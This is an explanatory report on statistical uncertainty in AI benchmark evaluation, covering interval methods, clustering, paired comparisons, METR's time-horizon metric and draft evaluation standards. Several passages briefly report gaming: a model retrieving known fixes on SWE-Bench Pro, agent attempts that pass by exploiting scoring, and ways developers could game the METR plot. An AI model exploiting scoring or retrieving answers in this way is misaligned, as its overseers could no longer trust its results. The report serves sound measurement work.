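NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's expected performance on the fixed questions of one benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same average score usually estimates both, but the uncertainty of the two estimates can differ a lot.

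Suppose the company asks its chatbot 200 questions. It always gets 150 of them right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over imagined repetitions of the test. If x is the chance of a right answer on a question, n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the company asks each one, then:

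standard error for these questions = √( mean of x(1 − x) / (nK) )

standard error for questions like them = √( (variance of x + mean of x(1 − x) / K) / n )

In this example, the mean of x(1 − x) is 0.025 and the variance of x is 0.135.

| Standard error (points) | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| For these 200 questions | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| For questions like them | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Treating every answer as a separate question | 2.8 | 1.3 |

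The last row shows the common mistake of treating 1,000 answers, from five runs on the same 200 questions, as answers to 1,000 different questions. The resulting standard error is more than twice as large as it should be for the score on these 200 questions, and half as large as it should be for the score on new ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of about the same size in real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and ran each problem five times. Pooling the runs typically made the intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the 99 problems and half as wide as they should be for new ones. With correct intervals for new problems, the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

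NIST evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, if a second version of the company's chatbot averaged 84% over five runs with similar consistency, the standard error of the difference on these 200 questions would be about 0.7 points. Its lead on those questions would be clear, but might still be due to the choice of questions.

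*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends estimating accuracy on the fixed benchmark when comparing two models on the same published problems or auditing a complete bank of items. When the problems stand in for other tasks, it recommends estimating accuracy over the wider population, or generalized accuracy. The company needs generalized accuracy because its patients will ask new questions.

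### Standard errors and related questions

When each question is run once, the formula for generalized accuracy reduces to the familiar one for a share p of right answers:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 80% on 200 questions, this gives 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 74% to 86%.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies commonly draw error bars of one standard error either side of a score. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it is nearly certain to. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, labelled as such. Even then, comparing bars by eye is unreliable. When two 95% intervals from separate samples just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so a difference can be significant even if the intervals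 overlap slightly.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. If s is the score on a question and s̄ is the average score, then:

clustered error² = standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

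The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster, such as two questions about one passage. If a model tends to do well on both or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into several languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

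A simpler formula helps when planning a test. If each cluster has m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the company's 200 questions cover 50 medicines, with four questions on each and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.9 points, and the 200 questions provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

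*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that the ordinary formula can badly understate uncertainty when many problems come from the same template. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark in which each template produces many problems with different details. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

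Ten templates are also too few to show how much templates vary. Resampling whole templates from the test, a standard way to allow for clustering, raised the coverage only to 85%. Qiu got coverage of at least 93% by estimating ρ from separate pilot questions and widening the intervals accordingly. Clustering matters less on SWE-bench Verified, where differences between software projects typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in results. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

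### Running the test more than once

Asking each question repeatedly reduces the noise in a system's answers, but it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most.

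They also calculated that, on their data, repetition is worth the money when a new, verified problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A smaller experiment with two or three runs is usually enough to estimate how much repetition would help. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

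Agents often vary more from run to run, because an early choice can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. It combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two ordinary runs usually differ by less, but the noise is still large enough to mislead. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

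Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, does not eliminate this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, partly because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. Zero temperature can also change the ability being tested, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can increase the variation between questions.

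### Comparing two systems

Suppose two versions of the chatbot answer the same 200 questions once each. The first scores 80% and the second 84%.

| | Second right | Second wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| First wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

If the versions had answered separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores would add up:

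unpaired standard error = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200 ) = 3.8 points

But they answered the same questions, and the 172 that both got right or both got wrong don't favour either version. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question, which is +1 for the 18 that only the second got right, −1 for the 10 that only the first got right, and 0 for the rest:

paired standard error = √( ((10 + 18) / 200 − 0.04²) / 200 ) = 2.6 points

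The 95% interval for the second version's lead runs from −3.5 to 11.5 points without pairing, and from −1.2 to 9.2 points with it. Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis shows a clear difference between the versions. Pairing is still worthwhile because it narrows the interval and only requires keeping the result for each question. Miller recommends that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors, since readers can't work these out from the two overall scores.

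The company could have predicted this result with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If V is the variance of the differences on single questions and δ is the true difference, then the number of questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

In the example, V is 0.138 and δ is 0.04, so the company would need about 680 questions. Without pairing, V would be 0.294 and it would need about 1,440. Halving the difference it wants to detect would quadruple the number of questions needed in either case.

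Miller uses a version of this formula that separates the variation between questions from the noise in each model's answers. In one example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, which is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes a variance of 1/9, but its other assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number to about 730. A benchmark would still need hundreds of questions to detect a difference that small. Repeated runs can help a comparison more than they help a single score. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

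### Small tests and perfect scores

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and benchmark size, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also contained it too rarely.

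A shortfall of 2.5 points is fairly mild, but near 0% or 100% the method can fail completely. If a system answers all 20 questions correctly, then p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the system is perfect.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It includes every true accuracy for which the observed score would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of from the observed score. If z is 1.96, the result is:

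( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 right answers out of 20, this interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the grader's recall of 40 out of 50 unsafe answers, it runs from 67% to 89%, as stated earlier, while the normal approximation gives 69% to 91%. The normal interval is symmetrical around 80%, but a true recall well below 80% is more compatible with the data than one equally far above it.

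A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each accuracy before the test. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the distribution after r right and w wrong answers is Beta(1 + r, 1 + w), and the interval contains its middle 95%. For the grader's recall, the interval is also about 67% to 89%. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one system is better than another. In a simple paired calculation, the second version of the chatbot has about a 93% probability of being better than the first. That is too weak for an announcement, but it's a good reason to choose the second version if the two cost the same.

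Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single scores. They found that Bayesian methods had the most accurate coverage for F1 and for small tests with related questions or paired models. The main simulations favour these methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution as the prior. With other distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal approximation's. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many are enough. That seems a good reason to use the better methods by default, since they take one or two lines of code.

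Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
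| 299 | 0.997% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% |

The company therefore needs 59 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 5%, and 299 to claim one below 1%. When n is more than about 30, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is approximately 3/n. A single failure raises the requirement for the 5% claim from 59 trials to 93. The company has to choose the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps testing until the results look good enough. The trials must also be independent, and 59 rewordings of one question about insulin are closer to one trial than to 59.

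### Mixed models

A generalized linear mixed model estimates the ability of the systems and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, if x is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, then:

log( x / (1 − x) ) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can take any value while x stays between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that each system's unknown ability is fixed, while the unknown difficulties are random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. Averaging x over that distribution gives the system's generalized accuracy.

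In NIST's tests, these statistical models gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals. They also reveal patterns that an average hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for those models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, a group of AI models averaged about 83%. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the tables task, but performance varied more between questions.

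The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that each question is equally difficult for every system. A leaked question breaks the second assumption because it is easy only for the systems that memorised it. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, for example by comparing the statistical model's predictions with the observed results. They can also add terms for related questions or for questions that suit a particular system. If the assumptions are badly wrong, a plain average with a wider interval is safer. NIST says that mixed models give similar estimates with better precision when they are well specified.

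### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals measure variation that the evaluator observed or assumed. They leave out errors that affect every run in the same way, and the effects of any condition the evaluator never changed.

A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong labels. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so the 95% interval around a score of 80% is about 3 points either side. But OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the interval doesn't include that error. Running the same tests again would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

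Leaked answers can shift a score by even more. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. But both drops, about 14 and 21 points, are several times what sampling error would explain on a test of this size.

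The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to results from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability = M / ( M + T / tasks + S / scaffolds + R / (tasks × scaffolds) )

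Here M is the variance between models, T reflects how far some models are better suited to particular tasks, S reflects how far some are better suited to particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. Adding tasks leaves S / scaffolds unchanged, so reliability soon levels off on a benchmark that uses only two scaffolds. On the nine benchmarks of one large leaderboard, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

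The same benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, with a reliability of at least 0.935. They can therefore help a buyer choose a product even if they are poor guides to which underlying model is best. The estimates for scaffolds are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

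Prompts and model graders add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that some published intervals cover only repeated runs on fixed items, and advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, the intervals of all neighbouring models overlapped substantially once the study included variation from different scaffolds. The study also found that averaging over several model graders reduced the variance more than any other single change. Correcting a grader's bias, as opposed to its noise, still requires human labels.

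An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that needed more memory than it previously had, so the test was measuring something slightly different. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the developers document the hardware and use the same setup for each model.

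Missing tasks also make a score uncertain. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model's score on the full benchmark would be 4.6 points higher if it solved all 23 missing problems than if it failed them all. These are the extreme cases, but calculating an interval from the 477 results means assuming that the missing problems are like the rest.

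Selective reporting produces a bias that the usual interval doesn't show. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points and a developer publishes the best of ten, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The same problem arises when developers try many prompts and report the winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes intervals that include the uncertainty from both choosing a winner and testing it. This helps only if the developer records every attempt, and outsiders who see one score can't tell how many others there were.

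Evaluators can account for some of these sources of uncertainty by varying them deliberately. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test that compares human and AI reasoning, placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, based on 37 questions and a sample of five people. After accounting for variation between runs, questions and people, the results showed with 95% confidence only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. The small samples of questions and people contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and variation between runs contributed less. Adding people or questions would therefore have reduced the uncertainty more than another five runs.

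### Are the questions a random sample?

An interval for generalized accuracy treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, but few benchmark developers choose them that way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to get.

Miller accepts that the larger population of questions is hypothetical. Treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from it lets evaluators use a score as evidence of an underlying skill, which is what most readers want to know about. Without this assumption, the score would describe only performance on those particular questions.

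Critics reply that wanting to generalize doesn't justify doing so. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), a study of agent comparisons, draws no conclusions about future submissions from its benchmark results. It argues that such conclusions would need either a sampling frame (a list of the population to draw from) or a good reason to treat the observed cases as interchangeable with new ones. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) raises a similar objection about AI tools that screen research papers for a literature review. If the tool has classified every abstract in the review and people have checked them all, the results cover the whole population, so an interval makes sense only if the researchers name another population it refers to.

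Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems instead of a random sample. They report intervals both for those problems and for a wider population, which they call an idealisation. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) describes the same distinction in survey statistics, where some methods treat a population as fixed and others treat it as a sample from a larger one. According to the paper, both approaches are legitimate, but researchers should choose between them deliberately.

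The critics are right that the formula can't make a convenience sample representative. If a benchmark contains only well-written questions, no interval calculated from it will show how a system handles badly written ones. But the interval is still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If it is so wide that a lead could easily be due to luck even with a perfect random sample of questions, an unrepresentative sample gives no better reason to believe the lead would hold elsewhere. Even a narrow interval can't establish a general claim without evidence about how the developers chose the questions.

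The company can avoid much of this dispute because it has a sampling frame, a list of every question patients asked last month. It can draw 200 questions at random and calculate an interval for the score on the full list. Several questions may come from one patient, so it should use standard errors clustered by patient or draw patients instead of questions. Applying the result to next month still assumes that patients will ask similar things, which the company can check by drawing a new sample.

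## A metric put to every test: METR's time horizon

Nobody can list all the work that people might give an AI system in the way the company can list every question its patients asked last month. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is based on a set of software and research tasks, though people often read it as a measure of work in general. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time.

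### From human hours to a horizon

METR has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to just under 30 hours. It times people on the tasks, has each AI system try each task several times, and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = slope × ( log₂ horizon − log₂ t )

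When t equals the horizon, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The fit finds the horizon and slope that best explain the passes and fails, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%.

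| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of log 4, or 1.39. This system reaches that rate 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings below its 50% horizon of 4 hours, at about 48 minutes. A system with the same 50% horizon and a steeper slope of 0.9 would have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 20 minutes.

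### What 50% and 80% assume about failure

As with the grader's threshold, the success rate that makes a task worth handing over depends on how much someone loses from a failure compared with what they gain from a success. Someone who loses as much as they gain breaks even at the 50% horizon, and someone who loses four times as much as they gain breaks even at the 80% horizon. On a one-hour task, the example system saves an average of 32 minutes if a success saves an hour and a failure wastes one. If a failure wastes four hours, using the system loses an average of 9 minutes.

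In a METR note on the metric's limitations (2026), Thomas Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. The example system would reach 98% only on tasks of under 3 minutes. METR does not publish horizons at such levels, and Kwa explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, every system's 99% horizon might be zero.

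A model can also have a 50% horizon while consistently passing some tasks of that length and consistently failing others. METR's main results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help little with many of the tasks it fails.

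### The people behind the hours

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

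The long tasks, which matter most for the strongest systems, have the weakest human data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), on the January update of the task set, reports human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. In a note for METR on modelling choices (2026), Alexander Barry compared repeated timings and estimates of the same tasks. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

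These errors don't cancel out, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest listed times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry thinks correcting for this could lower those horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR's average ignores that person. Kwa defends the choice by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

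The people METR timed also had to learn about each task from scratch. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need for similar work in their own job. A system with a 4-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than 4 hours.

### How METR scores the attempts

A program scores each attempt, so the horizon is subject to the same problems with automatic tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. METR's January update removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts. METR also uses language models, keyword searches and people to look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring, and several reviewers decide whether to change the result. This gives better protection than a pass rate alone, but it depends on reviewers recognising the shortcut.

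The time horizon measures success on tasks with clear, checkable goals, and work that passes those checks without cheating may still fall short of what an employer wants. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. This fits its finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### Private tasks, public topics

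METR keeps 194 of the 228 tasks private. It also adjusts each system's setup on a small development set before running the system on a separate test set.

Barry recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of these, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type, so real skill is a plausible explanation.

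Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. In 2025 the blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that then mattered for leading systems, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its score by focusing its training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa also acknowledges that developers can train on anything a program can mark, so such tasks tend to overstate performance in real work.

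### Intervals for the strongest systems

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, which accounts for some tasks being related. The table shows the intervals widening as systems neared the limit of the task set. The first three rows come from the January update, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

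| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12.5 |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve beyond METR's data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

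The time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Barry altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. METR had also made a mistake that flattened the curves further. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

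Reasonable changes to the method mostly lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6. Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise in the human times gave 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure and barely inside the published interval.

### The October 2026 re-analysis

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's public data on 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks to check whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes.

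Nguyen and Fithian's baseline was a version of METR's curve in which every system has the same slope. METR's headline method fits a separate slope for each system, but Barry had found that a shared slope predicts new results better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures, so their baseline was stronger than METR's published method.

Both of their new methods replace the straight line with a flexible curve f, which all systems share:

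log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the system − slope × f( log₂ t )

Model 1 makes only this change. Model 2 also allows a task to be easier or harder than its length suggests, and tasks in the same family to be unusually easy or hard together. It also allows a system's repeated attempts at a task to have similar results. If attempts were independent, the baseline would predict the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%.

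Nguyen and Fithian tested the methods by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, keeping each family whole so that near-duplicate tasks could not appear in both the fitting and test data. They fitted each method to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions with four proper scoring rules: log loss, the Brier score, and two that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. At the 80% level, a method loses 0.8 points if it predicts a success rate above 80% and the system fails, and 0.2 points if it predicts a lower rate and the system succeeds. This is the same four-to-one ratio as before. They calculated each score with three weightings (equal weight for each task, equal weight for each family, and a compromise between the two), which gave 12 measures.

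Both new methods had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures, but the measures reuse the same attempts, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 separate confirmations. When Nguyen and Fithian compared Model 2 with the baseline for one system at a time, most of the 95% intervals for the difference in predictive score included zero. For most individual systems, then, the data can't show that Model 2 is an improvement. The evidence that it is comes from pooling all 26 systems.

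The improvement was concentrated in systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so these tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For some of these older systems, the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly identical curves.

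The study also partly supports METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from Model 2 instead of the horizons, and rescaled them, the result almost exactly matched METR's published figures (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore track general ability on these tasks well even where they are poor estimates of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, so their results can't resolve doubts about either assumption.

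### Which readings the evidence supports

The best-supported reading is that the length of software and research tasks AI can do has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Kwa had already defended the metric on this basis in January, saying the long-run trend mattered more than any one system's horizon. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope. The January update changed at least a third of the task set and still gave a doubling time of about 196 days, though it reused the old estimates for the earliest systems. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, no way of handling the human times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

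The recent pace is less certain. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The times for most of the long tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could make progress look faster or slower than it was. Forecasts are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves that described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

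The horizon is a poor way to rank systems that are close together. METR's intervals are somewhat too wide for comparing systems, because systems tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. The horizon is also measured in the time a person would need for a task, not the time an AI can work unattended. A system usually finishes a "4-hour" task several times faster than a person would.

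Applying the figure to other kinds of work requires separate evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On video questions, the time humans took had little relation to AI success, so a time horizon for those questions would mean very little.

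Ordinary office work may also differ from the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found the horizons 33 and 41 times longer. But Naam extrapolated those horizons from another index of AI ability, so the gap reflects both errors in the extrapolation and differences between the tasks.

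In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, which reports that the abilities AI systems need for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI systems continued to improve exponentially on some abilities, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

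## What published standards require and how often they are met

METR decided for itself how to test its time horizon and how much to publish about it. Most evaluators can do the same, but government bodies have begun to publish standards that address many of the same issues as the six conditions for the company's grader.

### What the documents ask for

In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

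In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document, which builds on the NIST draft. It is also only advice, and is for third-party evaluators, who test systems that other organisations developed.

The European document is the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Code helps developers meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the evaluators meant to test instead of a flaw in the test, externally valid if it carries over to real-world conditions, and reproducible if other people can repeat the test and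 get a consistent result.

The table lists the main provisions relevant to the six conditions, with trivial and human baselines sharing a row. The first and last rows cover the broader question of whether scores support the claims people make from them. The Code's requirements are so general that its column shows only where each subject seems to fit.

| Subject | NIST draft | Network guidance | EU Code |
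|---|---|---|---|
| Score fits the claim | Set objectives, then choose benchmarks that meet them | Define the ability precisely and justify the choice of tasks | Internal and external validity |
| Sound labels | Debug the evaluation | Inspect items and check model graders against people | Internal validity |
| Held-out data | Consider the risk of contamination | Tune and test on separate items | Internal validity |
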